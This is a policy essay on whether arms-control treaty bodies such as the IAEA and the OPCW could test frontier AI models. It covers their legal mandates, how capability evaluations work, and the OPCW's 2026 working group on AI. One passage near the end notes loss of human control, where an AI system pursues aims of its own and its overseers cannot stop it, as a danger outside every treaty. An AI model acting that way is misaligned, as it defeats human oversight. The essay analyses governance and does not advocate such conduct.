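# Could arms-control treaty bodies evaluate the capabilities of frontier AI models?

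## What treaty bodies check and what AI evaluations measure

Arms-control treaties limit or ban particular weapons. A government that joins one gives something up and wants to know that the others have too, so many of these treaties provide for verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties' claims are true and whether they keep their obligations. Two states can verify a treaty by inspecting each other. Under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched the trucks leave its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

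With a hundred or more parties, mutual inspection becomes very hard to organise. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution in about 47% of cases, roughly ten times the bilateral rate. Such an institution is a treaty body, meaning an international organisation or secretariat that a treaty creates or assigns to carry out its obligations or check compliance with them.

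Since 2023, politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies have discussed whether an organization similar to the arms-control treaty bodies could oversee advanced AI. One version of the idea is that the existing bodies could assess what the most capable AI models can do. Whether that is sensible depends on what their inspectors do and what information a test of an AI model provides.

### Four arms-control regimes

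The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, counts nuclear material. States declare what uranium and plutonium they hold and where they keep it, and inspectors compare these declarations with what they find. They weigh and sample material, seal containers, run surveillance cameras and take swabs for traces of undeclared work. The agency calls this system of accounting, monitoring and inspection safeguards. It has to establish both that a declaration is correct and that it is complete, meaning that the state left nothing out. Completeness is much harder to establish. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It measures its detection targets in "significant quantities". A significant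 quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state could make a bomb; for highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one such quantity within a month. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of this goal in July 2025, when the two sides had yet to settle how inspectors would get into the Iranian facilities that military attacks had hit.

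Each year the IAEA publishes its conclusions about the states under safeguards. Sometimes it declines to draw one, as it now does for countries that still use an outdated version of the simplified agreement for states with very little nuclear material. If it finds a breach, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil 2024) describes how this worked with Iran. The agency found Iran in violation and reported it. Sanctions followed, leading to negotiations and a deal that took effect in 2016 with extensive inspections. In 2018 the United States withdrew, for reasons that had much to do with American politics, and the deal lost most of its effect.

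The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague monitors chemicals and the plants that make them. It carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and which all but four states have joined. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, from substances with little or no peaceful purpose, such as the nerve agent sarin, to those that industry makes in large quantities for ordinary uses. States declare their weapons and relevant industrial activity, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, reports that states declared 72,304 tons of chemical weapons, all now destroyed, and that the organisation had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries up to August 2025.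 The OPCW (2025) approved 210 more industry inspections for 2026, within a total budget of about €83 million. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the inspectorate at about 100 people.

If the identity of a substance is in doubt, samples go to designated laboratories, which must keep passing proficiency tests to keep that status. Ukraine, for example, sent in grenade and soil samples from the front. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), in all three resulting reports two laboratories independently identified CS, a tear gas that the convention allows for riot control but forbids as a method of warfare.

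The OPCW reports its findings to its member states, which decide what to do. In January 2016 it confirmed the destruction of everything Syria had declared, but it could never confirm that the declaration was complete. Of the 26 problems its staff had identified since 2014, 19 were still open in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Member states suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in 2021, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia, which has a veto, backed Syria. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of another state it suspects, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop it, but no state has asked for one in almost three decades. The secretariat also has little room to act by itself. After reports of chemical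 weapons use in Sudan's civil war, the Director-General told the Council that his staff had no authority to investigate on their own initiative.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, works under a treaty that is not yet in force. According to the CTBTO (2026), 179 states have ratified the ban on nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have all done so. Nine of those have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The organisation is therefore still formally a preparatory commission, though it has nearly 300 staff, a budget of about $130 million a year and a working monitoring network. Seismic stations detect shockwaves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and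 radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases. The full network is planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories; CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 stations and 14 laboratories as certified at the end of 2025. Within hours of a suspected explosion, every signatory receives its location, time, depth and magnitude. Any radionuclide detections come later and may show that the explosion was nuclear. The network detected all of North Korea's declared tests. The organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force, so for now it can only rehearse inspections.

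The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has 189 members, but no organisation implements it and no inspectors visit laboratories. A four-person Implementation Support Unit in the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office runs its meetings and collects annual reports in which states describe their laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. As of September 2025, members had submitted at most 113 reports in a single year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), so about 40% of them sent nothing even in the best year. A state that suspects another of violating the treaty can consult that state or ask the Security Council to investigate.

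Attempts to add verification move slowly because decisions need consensus. In December 2025, states at the annual meeting could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and they adopted the final report on the first of three scheduled days (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025). A working group on strengthening the treaty ended its August 2026 session with a short procedural report, and a seventh revision of its main draft circulated a week later (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). Biological weapons did not spread over the past half-century in the way many commentators feared, as CBW Events (2026) points out, so the slow progress alone does not make the convention a failure.

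### Frontier models and how people test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest that exist at the time. It is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software feeds the network text, images and other data, compares each output with the desired one and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and completed tasks. Training requires compute, a term that covers both the computing power used to train or run a model and the chips that supply it. Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months.

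Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, copy it or train it further. Nobody can yet tell what a model can do by reading its weights, and its developers did not specify its abilities in advance, so they have to find out by trying. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it usually does or what its developer allows it to do.

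Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into computer systems. That question is too broad to test, so the evaluator builds fifty small practice networks, each with a known security flaw and a secret string of characters that the model can reach by exploiting it. For each network, the model gets an instruction to find the string, a command line on a machine inside the network, and a limit on the number of steps. Software runs each command the model issues and returns the result, until the model submits an answer or reaches the limit. A short program then compares the answer with the secret string. If the model recovers 20 of the 50 strings, its score is 40%.

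That number depends heavily on how the evaluator ran the test. If a model has a one-in-five chance of succeeding at a task, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The 89% is what matters to an attacker who can try again, but a test that allows a single attempt will usually record a failure. Better instructions, extra tools or further training can also raise the score. "Elicitation" is the evaluators' term for the effort they put into getting a model's best performance, and two competent teams whose elicitation differs will report different scores for the same weights. The 40% also doesn't settle the original question, because practice networks have no security staff watching them.

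Developers run most of these tests, usually in the weeks before a release, because they hold the weights and employ the people who know the model best. They also have an interest in the result. Government evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests, some before release and with the developer's cooperation. Private testers, including the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, work partly with access that developers grant them and partly on models that anyone can use.

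### Evaluating, verifying and regulating

The "checking" of AI models covers three jobs that public debate tends to treat as one. Evaluating a model means testing it and reporting how it performed. Verifying a claim means establishing whether what a developer or government has said about a model is true. The claim might be that the model scored 40%, that the version on sale is the version the testers saw, or that no stronger model is running in another data centre. Verification may not involve any new test of the model. Regulating a developer means making rules for it and imposing consequences, such as a fine or a ban on release.

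An office can test capabilities, verify claims or impose consequences without doing all three. A national evaluator may test a model thoroughly but have no power to hold back its release, and a regulator may rely entirely on tests that the developer paid for. The treaty bodies specialize in verification and leave consequences largely to governments. An OPCW laboratory analyzing a soil sample is doing something close to an evaluation, but it does so to settle a claim about what a state has or did. Similarly, IAEA inspectors account for a country's uranium. They do not test how good a bomb its physicists could design, which would be much closer to what an AI evaluator does.

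The central difficulty is deciding what counts as dangerous. Laboratories can test whether a sample is sarin, and if two disagree, at least one has made a mistake. For AI, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues put it, the question becomes "is this capability dangerous?" Two evaluators can report different scores and both be right about what they measured. Even when they agree on the score, they can disagree about the danger, which depends on who will use the model, how well the targets can defend themselves, and how much better people do with the model than with other resources alone, which evaluators call uplift. The same chips can also train both a model for medicine and a model for cyberattacks, whereas sarin has no civilian use.

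Arms control has always involved judgement as well, so the contrast is easy to overstate. Chemists can identify a substance, but someone else has to decide what it was for. The tear gas CS is lawful for riot control but not as a weapon of war, and the laboratory result is the same in both cases. In February 2026 five European governments announced their conclusion that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had died with epibatidine in his body, a toxin that researchers had once studied as a possible painkiller. The OPCW's Director-General replied that any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone uses it to kill or harm people through its toxicity.

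The IAEA's significant quantity is also a judgement, about how much uranium is enough to worry over. Experts made that judgement in advance, so inspectors can measure against it. Governments could try the same for AI by agreeing on a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers an obligation such as notification or a halt, and on the exact test for whether a model has reached it. The inspector's task would then be much more like the chemist's. But such an agreement would go out of date quickly, because a test that is hard for models when diplomats choose it could be trivial by the time parliaments ratify the treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the 1997 inspection procedures for chemical weapons still largely hold because the weapons have not fundamentally changed, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

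### "An IAEA for AI"

The nuclear comparison entered general debate in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate. Days later he and two colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than today's. They described an international authority over every project above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. In June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that he favoured an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but that only the member states could create one. In November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and acknowledged that advanced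 AI might do catastrophic harm. They did not set up an inspectorate, but Britain and the United States announced national institutes for testing models.

People have since used the phrase for different institutions. According to Wasil, most versions combine safety standards, monitoring and global sharing of AI's benefits, and some would have the new body track advanced chips worldwide as the IAEA tracks uranium. Tracking chips resembles work that nuclear inspectors already do. But applying a capability threshold, such as the one OpenAI's leaders proposed, would require testing the models themselves, and nuclear safeguards offer no precedent for that. Wasil also reports the objection that governments founded the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made clear what nuclear weapons could do, whereas experts were still arguing in November 2024, when he wrote, over whether, when and how AI would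 become a comparable threat.

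## Whether existing treaties give a mandate to examine AI models

An international organisation's mandate is the set of powers that states have given it through its founding treaty, later agreements with particular states and decisions of its members. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations also had powers that its charter did not mention, if it needed them to do its job. The court set a limit on such powers in 1996, when it declined to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in war. It reasoned that the WHO's mandate covered the health effects of these weapons, which are the same whether or not their use is lawful, and did not extend to the legality of using them.

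The argument that treaty bodies may already examine AI models also depends on powers that no treaty spells out. The reasoning is that the treaty bans developing a weapon by any means, an AI model can help someone develop that weapon, and the treaty body has to check that states comply with the ban, so it may examine the model. If this is right, governments could skip years of negotiation.

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) examined how much AI models help people develop weapons, consulting specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over a year through interviews, a survey and a workshop. It concluded that AI was changing weapons development gradually and that many of the physical hurdles, including delivery, remained. That was in September 2025, and models have become far more capable since. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) records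 that in August 2026 the chair of the talks on the Biological Weapons Convention mentioned reports that people had used AI to design viruses not seen before in nature. The legal argument for a mandate requires only that a model help a little with weapons development. This is also its weakness, because chemistry textbooks and glass reactors help too, and nobody believes that this allows the OPCW to inspect every library. The mandate has to come from what each treaty bans and what it lets inspectors look at.

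### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons under any circumstances. It also forbids them to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do these things. It does not exempt software. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* concludes that any use of AI to develop chemical weapons would in principle fall under the article, and that reading is hard to dispute.

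Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and their types and quantities fit that use. If someone uses a model to design a new poison and makes it as a weapon, the ban applies even though the poison is not on the treaty's schedules. The definition also covers munitions, devices and the equipment designed for use directly with them. That equipment might include software that aims a chemical shell, but it does not include a model that can plan a synthesis. A state can therefore lawfully own such a model, but it breaks the treaty if it uses the model to develop a nerve agent as a weapon.

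The ban binds states, but most frontier models belong to companies. Article VII partly closes this gap. It requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing what the state itself may not do, and to tell the OPCW what laws it has passed. Someone who made sarin with a chatbot's help would be committing a crime in almost every country. It is less clear whether a government "assists" that person by letting the chatbot's developer sell it. The words "in any way" are broad, but under general international law a state that helps another's wrongdoing is responsible only if it knows the circumstances. A government that tolerates a careless developer more plausibly violates Article VI, which requires it to take the "necessary measures" to restrict toxic chemicals on its territory to permitted uses. Even then, the remedy is for the government to regulate, and the OPCW gains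 no right to test the chatbot.

The hardest part of the argument is establishing what the OPCW may check. Article VIII could be read generously as a broad mandate, since it sets up the organisation to ensure that states implement the convention's provisions, "including those for international verification of compliance with it". But the paragraphs that follow are narrower. The secretariat carries out the verification measures that the convention provides for, in the least intrusive way that still works, and requests only the information it needs for them. Under those measures, states declare chemical weapons, the facilities that produced them, and any laboratory or test site they have used since 1946 primarily to develop them. They also declare industrial plants that handle scheduled chemicals above set amounts, and plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals.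 The convention has no category for declaring software, data or computing.

The 200-tonne rule comes closer to an AI evaluation than anything else in the convention. Most of the plants it covers make harmless products. The negotiators included them because a plant that can make one complicated organic chemical may be able to switch to making a chemical weapon. They set a lower threshold, 30 tonnes, for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in nerve and blister agents. States have therefore accepted inspections based on what a facility could do, but they wrote the threshold into the treaty themselves and did not leave inspectors to derive it from Article I.

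Modern Diplomacy points out that none of this covers work done on a computer. Its example is MegaSyn, a drug-discovery system at the American firm Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which generated designs for more than 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The researchers made none of them, so the United States had nothing to declare.

Outside routine inspections, a government has to start the process. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can ask another for an explanation, which is due within ten days. It can also take the matter to the Executive Council and ask for a group of experts to examine the available information, or demand a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" on another member's territory. The OPCW as a whole has the authority to send inspectors to any member state in search of banned production, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett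 and colleagues, 2024) says, but its staff cannot make that decision themselves, as the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) confirms. An OPCW chemist worried about a particular AI model would have no procedure for starting an examination of it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention most clearly authorizes work on AI by requiring the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, to review scientific and technological developments that could affect the convention. Such a review is very different from inspecting one company's product. A Scientific Advisory Board advises the OPCW's Director-General, who used this review authority to set up a working group on AI in December 2024. The group reported in 2026. According to the OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides on the findings, the group considered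 only the science and left political considerations to the Director-General and the member states.

Lawyers also interpret treaties partly by how the parties behave, and so far that behaviour gives little support to a broad reading of the mandate. In March 2026 India took note of the working group's recommendations and stressed the right to peaceful uses of science under Articles VI and XI (Republic of India, 2026). In *The 30th Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), the Republic of Korea praised the secretariat and the advisory board for their attention to AI. A coalition of non-governmental organisations went further in *NGO Joint Statement* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025). It asked for international norms on AI in the chemical industry and for transparency about military systems, but none of its six requests was for a power to test models.

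### Nuclear safeguards

For nuclear weapons, the argument has a problem at an earlier step, because there is no universal ban on developing them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, and both may lawfully use them to design warheads. The other parties promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons. That promise does not include the word "develop", and governments have argued ever since about where manufacture begins. William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that evidence that a state's purpose was to make a bomb would tend to show a violation. By that test, a bomb-design model could be evidence against a state that had built it in order to get a bomb.

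The IAEA's powers come from its Statute, which is eleven years older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article II, the agency must promote atomic energy for "peace, health and prosperity" and ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Article III authorises safeguards on materials, equipment, facilities and information that the agency supplies or supervises. It also lets the agency apply safeguards to any of a state's activities "in the field of atomic energy" if the state asks. Such a request could readily cover a model for designing reactors, but some knowledge of physics does not by itself bring a general-purpose model into the field of atomic energy.

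An inspector's rights depend on the safeguards agreement between the agency and the country concerned. The standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nobody diverts it to weapons. Inspections are tied to that material, so they don't extend to model weights. The agreements with the United States and China are voluntary offers, and each government chooses which facilities are eligible for inspection.

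After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement now in force in more than 140 states. It requires a state to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls, even if the research involves no nuclear material. This could well include a model that a government had built to improve uranium centrifuges. The protocol's definition of such research lists conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, reprocessing and some waste treatment. It leaves out basic science and does not mention bomb design, so, read literally, it puts a centrifuge model closer to the inspectors' remit than a warhead model. At a site where declared research takes place, inspectors may look around, take environmental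 samples, use radiation detectors and examine production and shipping records relevant to safeguards. Any other method has to be an "objective measure" that the agency's Board of Governors has agreed to, and the Board has never agreed to a set of questions for an AI model.

The best precedent for a wider role is Iran. In December 2015 the IAEA reported its assessment that Iran had carried out computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. The agency has therefore judged weapons work done on computers, though it did so after years of suspicion about one state and under a road map that Iran had signed. The nuclear deal of the same year banned Iran from designing or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosions. Two years later Yukiya Amano, the agency's Director General, said that its tools for checking this part of the deal were limited,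 because Iran had made no commitment there to declare anything or give access. Russia denied that the IAEA had any authority over that part of the deal. A ban on "manufacture" is unlikely to settle the question of mandate, given that an explicit ban on a type of software did not.

### The test-ban treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention

Of the treaties considered here, the test-ban treaty most clearly gives no mandate to examine AI models. It bans carrying out, causing or encouraging a nuclear explosion. It does not ban designing a bomb or simulating an explosion on a supercomputer, which is how nuclear-weapon states maintain their arsenals without testing. Once the treaty is in force, inspections will serve only to clarify whether an explosion took place and who was responsible, and a model's abilities have no bearing on either question.

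The Biological Weapons Convention has the opposite problem. Article I bans developing biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, whatever their origin or method of production, so it clearly prohibits a pathogen designed with AI for use as a weapon. Article III bans helping others acquire such weapons. But the convention has no verification body, so there is no one to whom the argument could give the power to examine models.

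States have been trying to change this since 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. An earlier attempt to agree on a verification protocol failed in 2001. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists seven areas under negotiation, including compliance and verification, and scientific and technological developments. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report's text, according to CBW Events. The draft would create a mechanism for scientific advice, with annual reports to member states and temporary working groups, one of which could presumably study AI. It also proposes a working group on verification, open to all member states. Delegates still disagree on several points, including whether that group may discuss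 legally binding arrangements, a phrase the United States raised questions about in August.

The working group opened its final session on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish its work before a review conference in 2027. In a message that day, the UN Secretary-General pointed out that the convention still had no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Individual delegates had begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better, and CBW Events suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so a body working under it would investigate attacks and have even less to do with AI models.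 An agreement in the working group would bring scientific advice and more talks about verification, but not inspectors.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a company makes a Schedule 2 chemical at a declared plant and has trained a model there to propose new molecules. OPCW inspectors arrive for a routine visit to check that the plant makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, that production matches the declaration and that nobody is diverting anything to weapons. They may inspect reaction vessels, pipes and control equipment, interview staff and read relevant records. If the model runs the reactor, it is part of the control equipment and its logs are arguably records. If it sits on a research server and suggests ideas to the chemists, it has little to do with the inspection, though the inspectors can ask what it is for. If they happened to see a request for a route to a nerve agent in its logs, they could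 report it. But they could not test how well the model designs poisons, because that is outside the purpose of the visit and they may only use equipment that the member states have approved. They could not examine the same model at all if it were at a software firm with no chemicals on the premises.

A general chatbot that can explain how to synthesise a nerve agent is even further from the convention's mandate. Its developer in San Francisco is not a party to the convention, intends no harm and runs no declared plant. Companies already test for this danger. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) describes how Anthropic advertised for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives to design such evaluations. Sofi compares the job to that of an international verification officer who answers to a company's management, and notes that the OPCW cannot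 compel the company to submit its results or to coordinate with the secretariat before a release. Another government could put questions to the United States under Article IX. It could even request a challenge inspection of a data centre, which is certainly a "location". But it would have to allege that the United States itself might be violating the convention. The Executive Council can vote to block a request that is frivolous, abusive or "clearly beyond the scope" of the convention, and a request based on a chatbot's knowledge of chemistry would invite such a vote.

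Suppose that a defence ministry has trained a model on secret data about nerve agents. On paper, the convention covers this case best. If the ministry is seeking a new weapon, it has arguably broken Article I before making any of it, and it must declare any laboratory used primarily for such work. But a ministry may also want to know which agents get through its gas masks, and the convention permits research on protection. States report to the OPCW every year on their protective programmes, but an annual summary will not show what officers ask a model. An evaluation would not establish the ministry's purpose either, because a high score would show only that the model can supply a lot of information about nerve agents, which a good protective programme also needs. Inspectors would learn more from the ministry's instructions to the model and its plans for the results. To get access to those,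 another state would have to request a challenge inspection, and the ministry could still shield what it considered unrelated secrets.

The ministry's case shows a problem that better access would not solve. These treaties ban weapons and certain acts, while an evaluation measures only what a model can do. The result can support an investigation, much as a purchase record can, but it does not establish that a state has violated a treaty.

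### From voluntary study to a new treaty

A treaty secretariat can study AI, consult companies and advise governments without anyone's permission, and it can do more with consent. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW secretariat to provide "technical assistance and technical evaluation" to states in implementing the treaty. Britain asked for such help after the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, and the OPCW has made three technical assistance visits to Ukraine. The provision mentions the evaluation of chemicals and was not written with AI in mind, but it would be enough for a government that wanted OPCW chemists to help test a model, if the developer agreed. The mission that has investigated alleged chemical attacks in Syria since 2014 began similarly, when the Director-General set it up under his general authority to uphold the convention and Syria accepted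 it. A state could also ask the IAEA for help with a model that it uses in its own nuclear work.

If an evaluation depends on a developer's consent, the developer could choose which version of a model to submit, or withdraw consent when the results became embarrassing.

The member states could add to this mandate by a decision. If consensus fails at the OPCW, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria, a task the convention does not mention. Russia objected that the decision exceeded the treaty and intruded on the Security Council's authority. The resulting team went ahead anyway and was still working in Syria in September 2025, according to OPCW records. The Conference could use the same procedure to fund a permanent AI unit, invite voluntary declarations of models built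 for chemistry, or record its understanding that the "necessary measures" in Article VI include testing models before release. It could not force anyone to give inspectors access to a model. Syria's former government refused to deal with the identification team, and a state that voted against an AI decision could do the same.

A duty to give access would require states to change a treaty or conclude a new agreement. The thresholds for doing so differ a good deal.

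| Change | Who has to agree | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Technical change to the chemical convention's annexes | No member objects within 90 days; otherwise a two-thirds vote | Novichok nerve agents joined the schedules in 2020, two years after Salisbury |
| Amendment to the chemical convention's articles | A majority of all members votes yes, nobody votes no, and every state that voted yes ratifies | None |
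| Amendment to the IAEA Statute | Two-thirds of the General Conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of all members | A 1999 amendment to enlarge the Board still lacked enough acceptances 25 years later |
| New safeguards protocol on the model of the Additional Protocol | Each state for itself | More than 140 states in almost three decades |

The annex procedure is the quickest, but it applies only to administrative or technical matters. Adding a question about design software to the form for declared plants might count as technical. Bringing AI companies under inspection would not, because it would impose duties on an industry that the negotiators never considered, and any member could object on those grounds. A single vote against a full amendment defeats it, so the United States, China or any small state with a grievance could block one.

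In 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to accept nuclear inspections that went far beyond its safeguards agreement. In theory, the Council could also order a state to open its AI models to inspection, even if no treaty requires it. But the United States and China, whose models matter most, could each veto such an order.

A new treaty would have to win over the same two governments, but its drafters could write it to cover AI models explicitly. They could set capability thresholds, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention sets tonnage thresholds, and leave out states that have no models to inspect.

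### What falls outside every mandate

If the generous reading prevailed everywhere and every government cooperated, the OPCW could test a model's knowledge of chemical weapons and of a few toxins, such as ricin, that the chemical and biological conventions both cover. The IAEA could test whether the same model helps with nuclear weapons. No treaty body could test it for the rest of biology, which many evaluators consider the most worrying domain. The two bodies would examine the same weights for different dangers, and neither would have authority to follow up on what it noticed outside its own field.

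For some dangers, no treaty body would have a mandate to examine AI models. No arms-control treaty bans the development of software for cyberattacks, and the treaties on chemical, nuclear and biological weapons would not cover a model that can shut down a power grid, because it does no harm through toxicity, radiation or infection. No treaty covers loss of human control either, in which an AI system pursues aims of its own and the people responsible cannot stop it. Existing treaties assume that a state or a person intends the harm, which is not the case here. OpenAI's leaders were worried about superintelligence when they called for something like an IAEA in 2023, but the mandates that states have written would give the IAEA no authority over it.

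## What the treaty bodies have done about AI and what they lack

A clear mandate would be of little use to a treaty body whose staff could not test a model. The OPCW already has the power to advise a government that asks for help, but it needs people with the expertise to do so. It has discussed its readiness publicly and at some length, mostly through the working group on AI that reported in March 2026.

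### The OPCW's working group

The OPCW's scientific advisers have followed AI for more than a decade. Their 2012 report mentioned the growing databases of biologically active chemicals, and in 2018 they devoted a section to data science and AI. In October 2024 the OPCW and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 member states. The working group started on 1 January 2025 and had one year to work out what AI meant for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is 120 pages long.

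The group had 15 members from 14 countries. Three sat on the Scientific Advisory Board and twelve came from outside, according to OPCW slides. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consultancy Accenture chaired it. One member each came from Google DeepMind, the Austrian armed forces and a Chinese state research academy, and most of the others worked at universities. No member or invited speaker came from the British or American government institutes that test frontier models.

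The group met three times, twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, and held online meetings every two weeks from March to November. It heard 26 presentations: ten by its own members, three by OPCW staff and the rest by invited experts. Four subgroups covered chemical synthesis and automation, data, prediction and detection, and training, and the whole group then agreed on the findings by consensus. The group reviewed literature and expert opinion but did not test any AI models itself.

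One talk came close to a capability evaluation. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2025) records that Mariella Steinöcker of the Vienna University of Technology presented a case study on AI-generated retrosynthesis routes, which work backwards from a molecule to simpler ingredients and the steps that connect them. Steinöcker examined how the routes performed for precursors of chemicals that states had recently added to the convention's schedules. The subgroup on synthesis thought this kind of work could warn the OPCW of ways to make weapons without the controlled ingredients.

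The group also used AI to write its report. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to merge contributions and draft text, and an image generator produced illustrations that people then redrew. The glossary, also written with AI assistance, defines a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, as a program that imitates human experts using "knowledge bases and inference rules". That describes an expert system, a much older technology. The mistake is awkward in the OPCW's main publication on AI, but it is better evidence of poor proofreading than of incompetence, since the group included a Google DeepMind scientist and certainly knew the difference.

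The 16 recommendations fall into five areas.

| Area | What the group recommends |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1. Keep following AI after the group ends. 2. Follow automated laboratories and learn to evaluate their benefits and risks. |
| Outreach | 3. Strengthen links with UN bodies, AI safety initiatives and others. 4. Keep a list of vendors of AI software for planning chemical syntheses. 5. Form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and journals. 6. Draw up a list of signs that someone is misusing AI. |
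| Verification | 7. Build an AI system to process states' declarations. 8. Look for other uses in verification, such as spotting anomalies. 9. Evaluate and develop AI models for detecting and identifying chemicals. |
| Staff and training | 10. Hire data scientists and software engineers. 11. Train inspectors in virtual environments. 12. Simulate chemical plants and accidents. 13. Build a secure chatbot. 14. Use AI to map the chemicals around known warfare agents and possible new routes to them. |
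| Help for member states | 15. Set up a training programme on AI. 16. Pair states that are advanced in AI with states that are not. |

Seven of the sixteen (7 to 9 and 11 to 14) are about tools that the OPCW would use itself.

### Red-flag tests and who would run them

The group's report discusses testing by software vendors but never proposes that the OPCW test a general-purpose model. It draws on a 2025 article by Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues on AI models for biology, which proposed that the companies providing the models run "red-flag" tests, targeted evaluations to detect whether a model could give significant help with the most harmful kinds of misuse. The OPCW's group thought that vendors of synthesis-planning software, a specialised chemistry product, might do something similar before release, as well as checking who their users are and blocking requests for prohibited chemicals.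 The OPCW's role would be to know who the vendors are and talk to them.

The group explains this modesty by saying that nobody has given the OPCW authority to govern how people misuse AI. It also says that passive observation is not enough, and that the organisation could contribute to certification standards against misuse in chemistry. This is the group's most ambitious idea about models. A useful standard has to specify a test and a pass mark, and OPCW chemists would be well placed to suggest both. However, none of the 16 recommendations includes the idea.

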